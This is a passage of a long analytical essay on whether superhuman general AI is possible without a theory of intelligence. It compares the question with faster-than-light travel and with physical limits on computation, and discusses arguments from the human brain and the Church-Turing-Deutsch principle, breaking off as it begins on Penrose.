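# Whether superhuman general AI is possible without a theory of intelligence

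## What the question asks

Superhuman general AI, or superintelligence, is a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly all cognitive domains. Several companies have made it their stated goal. They have no accepted theory of general intelligence to work from. Nobody has explained human intelligence well enough to build it from the explanation, or proved that a machine could surpass it. Some people infer that superhuman general AI is a fantasy. Others think the missing theory matters little, because AI systems have kept improving without one. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because "possible" and "no theory" each have several meanings.

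### Narrow, general and superhuman AI

A narrow AI is competent only in a defined task or domain. Chess programs are the usual example. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would take general intelligence, as *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) recounts. Programmers then won at chess without it by treating the game as a search through a tree of moves and countermoves. The search works because chess has fixed rules, a fully visible board and a definite test for winning.

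Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Many of these tasks are very different from chess. One of Roitblat's examples is deciding whether to protect Venice from the sea by raising the city or building flood barriers, a problem with no fixed list of moves and no agreed test of success. Someone has to define the problem before anyone can search for an answer, and according to Roitblat, people still do this for today's models.

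The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and influential definition of the superhuman case in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as creativity in science. He left open what it runs on (a computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue) and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and are worse than one person at many things. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

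A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense must also be an AGI, so showing that AGI is impossible would rule out superintelligence too. Someone could accept that AGI is possible and still deny that superintelligence is, but *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that they would then have to suppose that machines' general intelligence is limited to roughly the human level.

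Researchers do not agree on what counts as AGI. One definition, common in expert surveys according to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), requires systems that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), instead splits general intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning and memory, and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. The same system can meet one definition but not another. When a team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, critics largely accepted the account of what the model did but disputed whether it counted, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). *Pathways to AGI* (2026) lists Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, among those who have suggested that current models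 are already a kind of AGI, while other commentators deny that anyone will ever reach it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), argues that the shared word creates an illusion of consensus. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement over whether AGI is achieved, near or possible to people using different definitions without saying so.

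Most of the dispute is about where to draw the line for human-level AI, so it matters less to the question of superhuman AI. A system that outdid the best people in practically every field would be past any such line, at least for work that doesn't require a body.

### Four claims inside "possible"

Whoever calls superhuman general AI possible may be making any of four claims. Each claim in the table below presupposes those above it.

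| Claim | What it says | Something that fails here but nowhere above |
|---|---|---|
| Logically coherent | The description contains no contradiction | A married bachelor |
| Physically possible | The laws of nature do not rule it out | A journey faster than light |
| Practically achievable | People could build or do it with knowledge and resources they could obtain | Getting a pack of cards into perfect order by fair shuffling |
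| Near | People will build or do it soon | A flight from London to New York in under an hour |

Three of these cases come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012), which opens with ten sentences about what cannot be the case, all true but for quite different reasons. The flight example is the most useful for everyday purposes. London and New York are about 5,600 kilometres apart, and a satellite in low orbit covers that distance in some twelve minutes, so the trip is physically possible, but nobody has built an aeroplane that can make it in an hour. "You cannot get to New York in an hour" is therefore true of travel with existing aircraft, but false as a claim about what physics allows.

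An outcome can be physically possible but out of reach in practice. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, and someone who had shuffled once a second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10¹⁷ of them. The laws of nature allow the next shuffle to produce the perfect order, but the chance is too small to rely on. Yet anyone can put the same pack in order in a few minutes by sorting it. What people can achieve therefore depends on the methods they could find, which may be very different from the one they are using.

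Physical possibility is a weak claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* defines a thing as physically possible if and only if it is logically consistent with the laws of physics, whether or not anyone knows how to bring it about. The claim that superhuman AI is near is stronger, because it is also about when it will arrive. Bostrom argued in 1998 that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2033, he will have been wrong about the date, but that alone would not make superhuman AI impossible.

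People also say "it's possible" when they mean only that nothing they know rules it out. Philosophers call this epistemic possibility, and it describes the speaker's evidence more than the world. The *Varieties of Modality* entry uses gold as an example. Before chemists determined gold's atomic number, nobody could rule out that it was 78. It is 79, and many philosophers think nothing with atomic number 78 could have been gold. So something can be possible as far as anyone knows but impossible in fact. Anyone who says that superhuman general AI is possible "because nobody has shown otherwise" has claimed only that it is epistemically possible.

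### What a missing theory leaves open

"There is no theory of superintelligence" is ambiguous in a similar way.

It can mean that no theory shows the thing can be done. Such theories do exist for other technologies, sometimes well ahead of the machine. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay from a research organisation that studies trends in AI, cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds that space travel requires. His reasoning rests on an equation that fits on one line:

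Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the speed the rocket gains, vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass with fuel and m₁ is its mass without it. Low orbit requires a speed of about 7.9 kilometres a second. With an exhaust speed of 4 kilometres a second, and ignoring air resistance and gravity, the fuelled rocket must weigh about seven times as much as the empty one. That ratio is demanding, but engineers can aim for it. The first rocket to reach space, a German V-2, flew in 1944. General intelligence has no agreed equivalent. No one has identified a measurable quantity that would guarantee general intelligence once it exceeded some value, and Roitblat points out that no one has a quantitative way to estimate how close current systems are.

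The phrase can also mean that there is no design theory, an account of general intelligence good enough to build from. Tsiolkovsky's equation is not a design theory for rockets, since it doesn't explain how to make a combustion chamber that stays in one piece. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, conceded in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) that neither he nor anyone else had a theory that could guide the design of an AGI as precisely as aerodynamics guides the design of flying machines, though he thought his own work was significant progress towards one.

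Or the speaker may mean that no theory predicts what a given system will be able to do. Engineers calculate the load a bridge will bear before they build it, whereas the makers of an AI model train it and then test it to find out what it can do. An old puzzle, which Roitblat uses to show how insight differs from brute force, also illustrates why a good test result is hard to interpret. The puzzle asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. One solver could try every arrangement and find that none works. Another could notice that each domino covers one black square and one red one, but the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Both solvers answer correctly, but only the second can answer at once for a larger board. A tester cannot tell from the answer alone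 which method produced it, a point Roitblat makes about AI tests in general, so the answer is poor evidence of how the solver will do on other problems.

These gaps are independent. Someone could prove that superhuman general AI is feasible without showing engineers how to build it, or build a system without being able to predict what it will do.

Lacking a theory of intelligence is different from having a theory that rules out superhuman general AI. For some two thousand years, geometers tried to find a way to divide any given angle into three equal parts with an unmarked ruler and a compass. They knew only that nobody had succeeded until 1837, when Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists and that there was no point in looking further. Saying that no theory supports superhuman general AI puts us in the position of geometers before 1837, and leaves open whether someone will prove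 it impossible.

### Who holds what

The main positions differ over which of the four claims fails, if any does. Leaders of the large AI companies mostly hold that superhuman general AI is possible and approaching; a 2024 study for the US State Department, quoted by Roitblat, reported that all the leading laboratories had declared an intent or expectation of reaching it by the end of the decade or earlier. Roitblat himself thinks general intelligence may be achievable but will take discoveries that have not yet been made and are hard to predict. The physicist David Deutsch also thinks a new idea is needed, though he holds that a universal computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. Other critics attack the concept. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that "general" intelligence is a coherent notion, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026)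 argues that human intelligence was never general, so definitions of AGI modelled on people fail. As its title suggests, the paper objects to the word "general" and not to the idea that machines can be superhuman. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go furthest, arguing in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible.

### Three arguments

Much of the public debate runs on three shorter arguments, and each has a premise that its users seldom state.

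The argument from progress:

- Premise: AI systems solve a growing range of problems, and solve them better each year.
- Conclusion: superhuman general AI is possible.

The unstated premise is that the improvement so far has been in general intelligence, or in something that leads to it, and that it can continue past the human level. Landgrebe and Smith, who reject the argument, note that people often read the steady rise of benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test problems) as a sign that general intelligence is approaching. People often draw the stronger conclusion that such AI is near.

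The argument from failure:

- Premise: researchers have tried to build a general AI for decades.
- Premise: superhuman general AI does not exist.
- Conclusion: it never will.

People have been trying to build such machines for decades. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted in a speech published in 1958 that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind. To conclude from the failures so far that people can never succeed, one has to assume that past attempts are a fair guide to all future ones. Some sceptics make only milder claims. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey written against the sceptics, lists several, including that advanced AI is centuries away and that no clear path leads to it from current methods.

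The argument from faster-than-light travel:

- Premise: people can imagine travelling faster than light, but they cannot attain it.
- Premise: people can imagine superhuman general AI, and no theory shows how to attain it.
- Conclusion: superhuman general AI is unattainable too.

The roboticist Alan Winfield has made this comparison, but he drew a more modest conclusion from it. Winfield (2014), in *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, asked readers to imagine being so frightened by the possible misuse of faster-than-light travel that they wanted all research on it stopped. He argued that worry about runaway AI takes attention from dangers such as climate change. He also judged the gap between the computing of the day and human-level AI to be as wide as the one between current spaceflight and practical faster-than-light flight. Even a gap that wide might be crossed, so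 the argument above goes further than Winfield did. It depends on the unstated premise that whatever puts faster-than-light travel out of reach applies to superhuman general AI as well.

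## Faster-than-light travel, which physics appears to forbid

According to Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905), no engine, however powerful, could accelerate a ship to the speed of light, because the energy needed would grow without limit as the ship approached that speed. The theory also implies that a faster-than-light signal could arrive before anyone sent it.

### Why no engine is enough

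Relativity departs from everyday mechanics by an amount that depends on the Lorentz factor:

γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is an object's speed and c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. For an airliner γ is so close to 1 that nobody notices the difference. As v approaches c, the expression under the root shrinks towards zero and γ grows without limit. The energy needed to bring a mass m from rest to speed v grows with it:

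E = (γ − 1) × m × c²

| Speed | γ | Energy for 1 kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 2.3 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules |
| 0.99c | 7.1 | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules |
| 0.9999c | 70.7 | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ joules |
| c | infinite | no finite amount |

Accelerating one kilogram to 99 per cent of the speed of light takes roughly half as much energy as the electricity the United Kingdom uses in a year. Reaching 99.99 per cent, a speed about one per cent higher, takes more than eleven times as much energy.

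Engineers at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva have encountered this limit. They injected protons at about 0.999998c and then raised their energy about fifteenfold, which increased their speed by about two millionths of c.

### A reply that arrives before the question

The energy argument applies only to things that start out slower than light, so it doesn't cover a signal made of something that always travels faster. A second argument covers such signals too, and it needs only two facts from relativity. The laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant speed, and each of two such observers finds that the other's clock runs slow by the factor γ.

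Suppose Alice and Bob pass each other in spaceships at a relative speed of 0.8c and set their clocks to zero at that moment. At that speed γ is 5/3, so each finds the other's clock running at three fifths of the normal rate. Each ship has a transmitter that sends messages at 4c relative to that ship.

1. On day 160 by her clock, Alice sends Bob a message. By her reckoning it catches him on day 200, because 40 days at 4c and 200 days at 0.8c both cover 160 light-days.
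2. Bob's clock has been running slow by her reckoning, so it shows three fifths of 200 days, which is day 120, when he gets the message.
3. Bob replies at once. By his reckoning Alice is the one moving away, and his reply catches her on day 150, because 30 days at 4c and 150 days at 0.8c both cover 120 light-days.
4. Alice's clock has been running slow by his reckoning, so it shows three fifths of 150 days, which is day 90, when she gets the reply.

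Alice therefore has Bob's answer seventy days before she writes to him. Each message moves forward in time for the person who sends it, but observers in relative motion disagree about the order of events that are too far apart for light to travel between them. By Bob's reckoning, he received Alice's message on day 120 and she sent it on about day 267.

Gregory Benford, David Book and William Newcomb turned this into a paradox in 1970. Two people agree that the first will send a message at three o'clock unless one has reached him by one o'clock, and that the second will answer it with a message that arrives at one. The exchange then takes place if and only if it doesn't. In 1907, Einstein had seen no logical contradiction in an effect that comes before its cause, but he thought it so contrary to all experience that such signals must be impossible.

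The paradox would disappear if the messages traveled at 4c relative to one special frame of reference, whoever sent them. Bob's reply would then reach Alice after she wrote. But this requires giving up the principle that the laws of physics are the same for both of them.

### The warp drive

Alcubierre (1994), in *The warp drive*, looked for a way round within general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Nothing can overtake a light ray passing right beside it, but the theory sets no such limit on how fast space itself may stretch. Alcubierre described a bubble of space that contracts in front of a ship and expands behind it. His metric, the formula for the separation between nearby events, is (in units where c = 1):

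ds² = −dt² + (dx − v f dt)² + dy² + dz²

Here v is the bubble's speed, and f is a function that equals 1 at the ship and falls to 0 outside the bubble. Where f is 0, the formula describes ordinary flat spacetime. At the ship, f is 1 and dx equals v dt, so the bracket is zero and ds² = −dt². The ship's clock therefore agrees with clocks at home, and the crew feel no acceleration, however large v is.

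The difficulty appears when one asks what matter would bend space this way. Einstein's equations give the energy density that an observer drifting through the bubble would measure:

ρ = −(1/8π) × v² (y² + z²) / (4r²) × (df/dr)²

where r is the distance from the ship. Apart from the minus sign, nothing in the formula can be negative, so ρ can never be positive. It is below zero almost everywhere that f changes, and f has to change somewhere or there is no bubble. Ordinary matter has positive energy density. Quantum theory does permit small regions of negative energy, for instance between two closely spaced metal plates (the Casimir effect), and Alcubierre took this as a reason not to write the idea off.

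The negative energy a ship would need depends heavily on its design. Pfenning and Ford, in *The unphysical nature of "Warp Drive"*, applied a proposed quantum limit on how much negative energy can exist and for how long. They found that the warp bubble's wall could be no more than a few hundred Planck lengths thick (a Planck length is about 10⁻³⁵ metres). With a wall that thin, according to *On the (im)possibility of warp bubbles*, a bubble 100 metres in radius moving at about the speed of light would need negative energy equivalent to 6 × 10⁶² kilograms, ten orders of magnitude more than the mass of the visible universe. A redesign with a microscopic outer surface and a roomy interior cuts that to roughly the mass of a star. The quantum limit is also open to doubt, because *Counter example to a quantum inequality* describes a simple model in which a general form of it fails.

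Jusufi and Lobo (2026), in *Quantum-gravity-inspired Alcubierre warp-drive geometries*, describe a warp bubble with a thick, smooth wall. For a bubble 100 metres in scale moving at the speed of light, their formula gives a total energy equivalent to about minus 6 × 10²⁷ kilograms, or about three times the mass of Jupiter in magnitude. The negative energy density still peaks at a magnitude of 3.7 × 10³⁷ joules per cubic metre, more than a thousand times the energy density of an atomic nucleus. They do not claim that the bubble would be stable or that quantum theory would allow such a thick wall.

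Eliminating the negative energy has been harder than reducing it. In 2020, Erik Lentz proposed a warp drive that he believed would run on positive energy alone. Celmaster and Rubin (2025), in *Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives*, recalculated it, found regions of negative energy, and traced the discrepancy partly to a sign error. Other designs look better than they are because their designers checked the energy for only one observer. The usual requirement is that no observer, at any speed, should measure a negative energy density. *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes* (2026) reports that, in the wall of one recent design, checking only the standard observer misses about 73 per cent of the places where some faster-moving observer would find a violation.

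Hanks (2026), in *Could warp drives ever be possible?*, reports that a growing number of physicists wonder whether they might be. Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron (2026) are much more skeptical in the most thorough recent review, *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes*. They list 37 errors in the literature, many of them in papers that claim a "physical" warp drive. They also point to problems besides energy, including earlier researchers' finding that a crew could not create or steer a faster-than-light bubble from inside it. In the one computer simulation that Barzegar and colleagues consider sound, Alcubierre's bubble was unstable even below the speed of light. They think warp drives are worth studying as thought experiments that test general relativity.

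Even a working warp drive would still have the problem of Alice's early reply. Alcubierre's bubble doesn't allow trips into the past, but he suspected that a similar design would. Celmaster and Rubin report that Barak Shoshany has since proved this for a large class of warp drives, under certain conditions.

### How final the prohibition is

The case against faster-than-light travel rests on several premises, some more secure than others. The premise that nothing can be accelerated past the speed of light through ordinary space is about as well tested as anything in physics. A better theory may replace relativity, but it would have to give the same results for the protons in Geneva's particle accelerator, just as relativity gives Newton's results for cannonballs.

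The case against warp drives is weaker, because general relativity does not by itself forbid negative energy. Physicists rule it out with a separate assumption about matter, and not every assumption of this kind holds. For example, the dark energy that drives the universe's accelerating expansion violates the strong energy condition. The best theorem against warp drives shows that the standard designs all violate the null energy condition, the least demanding of the usual requirements on energy. But its proof assumes that space becomes flat far from the ship, and Barzegar and colleagues note that the violation might be avoidable without that assumption.

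Wantzel proved that no one can trisect every angle with a compass and an unmarked ruler. His proof will never be overturned, but anyone who may put two marks on the ruler can trisect any angle. It is therefore useful to ask which conditions of an impossibility proof people could do without. To make faster-than-light travel possible, someone would have to find a large supply of negative energy and a way to control it, and then explain what happens to cause and effect. Scientific revolutions can also rule out things that older theories allowed. Newton's mechanics set no speed limit, but special relativity, a better theory, introduced one.

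### Whether everything that is not forbidden is achievable

David Deutsch has proposed a general rule for such cases. In a passage from chapter 3 of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which the essay *Travelling at the speed of light* quotes, he divides all conceivable physical transformations into two classes. Either the laws of nature forbid a transformation, or it is achievable given the right knowledge. His argument runs as follows:

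- Suppose there were something that no technology could ever achieve, whatever knowledge people brought to it.
- That would be a regularity in nature, and one that people could test.
- All regularities in nature have explanations.
- The explanation of this one would be a law of nature or a consequence of one, so the laws would forbid the thing after all.

If this is right, and no law forbids superhuman general AI, then some body of knowledge would be enough to build it. The strength of this result depends on what "achievable" means. Applying the rule to things that are permitted but very hard would show how strong it is.

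Some feats are hard because they take too much energy. Relativity allows a 1,000-tonne ship to travel at 0.9999c, but getting it to that speed would take about 6 × 10²⁴ joules, roughly what humanity uses in ten thousand years. Deutsch can accommodate this, because he defines a transformation as something done in a given time with given resources. Conservation of energy forbids the trip if the resources are a century of humanity's present energy supply. The trip is allowed for a civilisation that could collect the Sun's output, because the Sun gives off enough energy in about a sixtieth of a second.

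Others are too complicated for anyone to do at present. One of Deutsch's examples is turning air and water into a tree. Seeds do it using knowledge stored in their genes, but no engineer can do it without a seed. The rule gives the right answer here, since the knowledge exists.

Search is the most awkward case for Deutsch's rule. A modern encrypted file may have a key of 256 binary digits, which allows about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 4 × 10⁵¹ years to try them all. Yet no law of nature stops a person from typing in the correct key, which would take about a minute. The rule holds here because the "right knowledge" is the key, but that doesn't help someone who lacks the key and has no practical way to find it unless somebody discovers a flaw in the cipher.

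"Achievable" in Deutsch's sense means that some possible knowledge would be enough to achieve the goal. It does not mean that people will find that knowledge, or that they could find it before their time or money ran out. The rule also depends on the premise that every regularity has an explanation, which he asserts in the passage without proving. Even if that premise is true, the rule is consistent with nobody ever building a superhuman AI, as long as the reason is that nobody ever works out how.

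### What would play the part of relativity for AI

A law that ruled out superhuman general AI, as relativity appears to rule out faster-than-light travel, would have to identify a quantity that general intelligence depends on and show that it cannot exceed a certain value. That value would have to be high enough to allow human brains and low enough to rule out anything much better. No known law of physics does this. Landgrebe and Smith have instead proposed mathematical obstacles, which need separate treatment.

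The nearest candidates for a physical law that forbids superhuman AI are the limits on computation. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which at Landauer's minimum would be enough to erase 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use even less energy per operation.

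In 1962, Hans Bremermann combined E = mc² with quantum theory to derive a much higher ceiling of about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram of computer. Relativity also limits how quickly the parts of a computer can communicate, since no signal can travel faster than light.

Judging whether any of this constrains AI requires an estimate of how much computing the brain does, and the published figures vary enormously. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Most of his estimates lay between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷, and he thought it unlikely that more than 10²¹ would be needed. Simulating a brain in detail is harder than matching its performance. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that it would take about 10¹⁸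 operations a second for a model of neurons firing and about 10²² for one that includes the neurons' electrical behaviour.

| Limit | What it allows | The brain, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's bound, at 20 watts and 300 kelvin | 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second | Perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second |
| Bremermann's limit, for 1.4 kilograms | 2 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second | The same |
| Signal delay across 15 centimetres | 0.5 billionths of a second, at the speed of light | About 1.5 thousandths of a second, along a fast nerve fibre |

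The first row needs a conversion because an operation is not the same as an erasure. If each operation erased 100 bits, Landauer's bound would still allow a 20-watt machine 7 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, which is 700 times the top of Carlsmith's main range. The most detailed simulation would need more than 20 watts. But an AI need not run on so little power, and the bound would allow a 20-megawatt machine a million times as many operations a second.

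Signal delay matters more for very large machines. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, so a computer spread over the planet could not work as one tightly connected unit at high speed. A computer the size of a brain does not have this problem, because its signals can travel about a million times faster than a nerve impulse.

None of these limits falls anywhere near the human level, so none of them rules out superhuman AI the way the speed of light appears to rule out faster travel. However, they limit only the operations a computer can perform, and performing enough operations doesn't make a computer intelligent. Nvidia's H100 processor, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. If Carlsmith's central guess is right, a single chip has had roughly the brain's computing power for years, but that power alone hasn't made it as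 capable as a person. The chip still lacks the right software, and the laws of physics don't show how to write it.

### Who has made the comparison

Winfield used a comparison with faster-than-light travel to argue that human-level AI is very far off, and Steven Pinker has made a related comparison with perpetual motion. Others contrast AI with faster-than-light travel. The blog post *What do you think about machines that think?* argues that current physics makes faster-than-light travel unlikely, whereas no known feature of reality would prevent an engineered machine from thinking, though someone may yet discover one. Wolfram (2012), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, made the same distinction when a reader asked which science-fiction ideas were achievable. He guessed that AI would arrive gradually and that faster-than-light travel, at least as people now conceive of it, was "outright impossible".

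Faster-than-light travel requires getting past a well-tested law or finding a large supply of negative energy, and nobody has shown that building superhuman general AI requires anything similar. I think this difference defeats the argument that such an AI is unattainable for the same reason as faster-than-light travel.

No known physical law forbids superhuman AI, but that isn't evidence that there is a way to build it. No known law forbids a material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure either, but a chemist still wouldn't know which elements to mix, or whether any mixture will work. Taken alone, the missing prohibition means only that we can't rule out superhuman AI. There is better evidence that human-level general intelligence is possible, because the human brain already has it.

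## The human brain, an existing general intelligence

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its electrical signals. With one of these, a person can learn chemistry, run a shop or work out what to do about flooding in Venice. People who think AGI is possible often argue from the brain:

1. The human brain is a physical system.
2. The human brain produces general intelligence.
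3. A universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, can simulate any finite physical system.
4. Therefore some program would make a computer generally intelligent.

Most of the dispute is about simulation, and few people on either side reject the first two premises. Even Landgrebe and Smith, who hold that AGI is impossible, describe their position as a version of strict materialism. A brain also needs senses and years of upbringing before it can do much, but a simulated brain could have cameras and teachers.

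### The Church-Turing thesis and its extension to physics

In 1936, when a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, Alan Turing wanted to know what such a person could work out by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* calls a method "effective" if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, finishes in finitely many steps, and can be carried out by a person with pencil and paper and no insight. Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. The Church-Turing thesis holds that such a machine can compute whatever a person can compute by an effective method. Turing also proved that one of these machines, the universal Turing machine, can imitate any other when given a description of it. An ordinary laptop is universal in the same sense, apart from its limited memory.

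Some problems cannot be solved by any Turing machine. For example, no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behaviour and then does the opposite, which would make the prediction wrong.

The Church–Turing thesis is about people following rules, so it doesn't settle what a brain can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes several well-known philosophers who have written as if it did, including Daniel Dennett and Paul and Patricia Churchland. In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) examined the main arguments that use the thesis to show that minds work by computation, and judged them unsound. He argued that whether minds work that way is an empirical question.

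The argument from the brain therefore needs a claim about physics, which Deutsch (1985) supplied in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*. The claim, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, is that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could exist. A simulation is perfect, in Deutsch's sense, if nobody could tell the programmed computer apart from the original by testing their inputs and outputs. If the original behaves randomly, the simulation only has to produce each result with the same probability.

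A Turing machine cannot meet this standard for the systems of classical physics. Their states vary continuously, like the position of a pointer on a dial, so there are more states than finite inputs to distinguish them. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and showed that it can perfectly simulate any system with a finite number of distinguishable states, even one that exchanges heat with its surroundings, as a brain does.

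Many later statements of the principle are weaker. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), for example, requires only that the simulation can be made as accurate as desired. An ordinary computer can simulate any finite quantum system this way, but *Quantum gravity computers* points out that the time required generally grows exponentially with the size of the system. A full description of 300 particles with two states each takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

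Deutsch applied the principle to AI in a 2012 essay (abridged in Oxford Martin School, 2012). He wrote that AGI "must be possible" because a program on a general-purpose computer can emulate anything that the laws of physics require objects to do, to any level of detail, "provided it is given enough time and memory". The time and memory needed can be very large, as with the 300 particles. He also thought that nobody would build an AGI without first understanding what brains do.

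### A claim about nature

In his 1985 paper, Deutsch showed only that quantum theory is compatible with his principle, and he left open whether every finite system in nature obeys it. He went further in his 2012 essay, writing that the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics.

Deutsch was also clear that it could be false. It is logically possible for a physical device to compute something no Turing machine can, such as whether any given program will stop. A theory that predicted such a device would be testable, because a program that the device had classified as never stopping might stop when run on an ordinary computer. Deutsch thought that even addition is computable only because the laws of physics happen to permit machines that add.

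*The Church-Turing Thesis* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2019) reviews possible exceptions proposed by physicists and mathematicians. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the ordinary equation for waves in three dimensions can produce uncomputable behaviour from computable starting conditions, though nobody knows whether those conditions can occur. István Németi and colleagues imagined an observer who flies into a rotating black hole and leaves a computer running on Earth. Gravity slows the observer's clock so much relative to the computer's that the computer finishes an endless calculation before the observer's clock reaches a certain time. Copeland and Shagrir know of no evidence that the actual universe contains anything uncomputable, but they think it "most premature" to conclude that it doesn't.

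Another doubt is whether a computer with finitely many states is enough. *Computable functions, quantum measurements, and quantum dynamics* points out that natural processes may involve infinitely many, and that nobody had shown how to simulate all of those well. Deutsch had a partial answer from the physics of black holes, which suggests a limit on the number of distinguishable states inside a surface of area A:

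N = exp(A × c³ / 4ħG)

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant and G is the gravitational constant. For a sphere ten centimetres in radius, big enough to hold a brain, the exponent is about 10⁶⁸, so N is extremely large but finite.

The argument from the brain also does not need most of the principle. Even if a black hole could compute something that no computer can, a computer might still be able to simulate a brain. An exception to the principle would affect the argument only if brains used it.

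### Landgrebe and Smith's objections

In October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith objected to using the principle in this way. They pointed out that it is an unproven conjecture about physics. They added that modern physics has only very incomplete models of nature, most of which suit artificial or highly idealised settings.

Deutsch would agree that his principle is a conjecture. So is the conservation of energy, although physicists have tested that far more thoroughly. The objection is a good reason to be less than certain that a computer could simulate a brain. But someone who claims that AGI is impossible needs a reason to think that a computer couldn't, and the objection doesn't provide one.

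Their next objection is more serious. Quantum theory describes how an isolated system changes over a time t by the formula:

U(t) = exp(−iHt/ħ)

The Hamiltonian, H, encodes the particles' energies and interactions. To use the formula for a brain, someone would need to know H, the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody has such a model or any way to measure the starting state.

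They are right about that, but the argument from the brain is meant to show only that a suitable program exists. Landgrebe and Smith accept that their thesis is compatible with simulating a brain in principle. When they call AGI impossible, they mean that nobody could ever obtain the necessary models in practice. Whether that is true depends on whether copying a brain particle by particle is the only way to get a generally intelligent program.

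An AGI probably doesn't need to simulate every particle in a brain. Even Deutsch's perfect simulation has to match only the brain's inputs and outputs, and *Simulation Quantization* (2014) notes that the simulation's internal workings may be quite different. Building an AGI is easier still, because it doesn't have to match any particular person. No two people's brains have the same arrangement of particles, yet both people can learn to drive. Within one brain, heat rearranges the water molecules trillions of times a second without interrupting the person's thinking. General intelligence therefore can't depend on the exact state of all 10²⁶ particles.

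Nobody knows, however, how much detail a model of the brain can leave out. It might need only the pattern of connections between neurons, or it might need much of their chemistry too. *Why no AGI?* (2015), a Conscious Entities blog post replying to Deutsch, argues that no list of atomic arrangements picks out all possible vehicles, because almost anything can serve as a vehicle and a thing's purpose makes it one. If the same is true of intelligence, engineers could not use a complete description of a brain's atoms to work out which features to keep. An accurate simulation of all the atoms would still include those features, just as a simulated car would have wheels that turn.

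Landgrebe and Smith argue on mathematical grounds that no one could model the whole brain, even coarsely, because they think brains and their surroundings are non-ergodic.

The remaining objection is that an exact simulation of one brain would follow a single possible history and could not predict an open environment. But people can't predict an open environment either. Landgrebe and Smith themselves write that the human brain can respond suitably to unpredictable processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. A simulation that gave the brain's response to every input, including inputs the brain had never received, would have the same ability. A recording of the brain's past behavior would not, but a recording isn't a simulation in Deutsch's sense.

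### Penrose and physics that no computer can simulate

The physicist Roger Penrose accepts that the brain is a physical system but denies that a computer could simulate it. His argument, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that cannot be proved within any given set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply, provided the set is consistent and covers basic arithmetic.

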